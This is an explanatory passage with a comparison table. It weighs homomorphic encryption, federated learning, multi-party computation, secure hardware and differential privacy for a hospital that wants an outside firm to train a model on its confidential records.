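| Method | What it hides | From whom | What the hospital must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE | Records and policy | The firm | The encryption | Very slow training |
| Federated learning | Raw records, but not updates | The firm | That the updates reveal little | Training on its own computers |
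| Multi-party computation | Records and policy | Each server | That the servers do not collude | Constant messages between servers |
| Secure hardware | Records and policy | The server's operator | The processor, its software and anyone who can reach the server | Special hardware |
| Differential privacy | Each record's influence | Anyone who sees the policy | The firm, which sees the records | A less accurate policy |

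FHE's main advantage is that the hospital does not need to trust the firm, a second company or a chip manufacturer to keep its records confidential. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) makes the same contrast with hardware, describing the guarantees of homomorphic encryption as "purely cryptographic". This advantage matters most for a data owner with very sensitive records and no partners. The hospital's task also suits FHE because the network could be small, the records are complete before training starts, and nobody needs the policy the same day. After training, doctors could decrypt the policy and run it on the hospital's own computers at normal speed.

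But a network small enough to train under FHE is usually small enough for the hospital to train without help on an ordinary computer. If the hospital lacks only expertise, the firm could send its training program for the hospital to run offline, so the records would never leave the building. FHE is worth the extra computation mainly when the firm also has something to keep secret, such as a training program it won't let customers copy.

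For larger models, secure hardware is currently more practical, provided the hospital accepts the risk of tampering. Google, for example, trains its keyboard models in secure hardware, while its homomorphic encryption tool HEIR, which Kun presents, converts already trained models to run on encrypted inputs. A group of hospitals with their own computers could use federated learning and encrypt the updates, which requires far less encrypted computation than training on ciphertexts. If the hospital plans to publish the policy, it also needs differential privacy, whichever other method it chooses.
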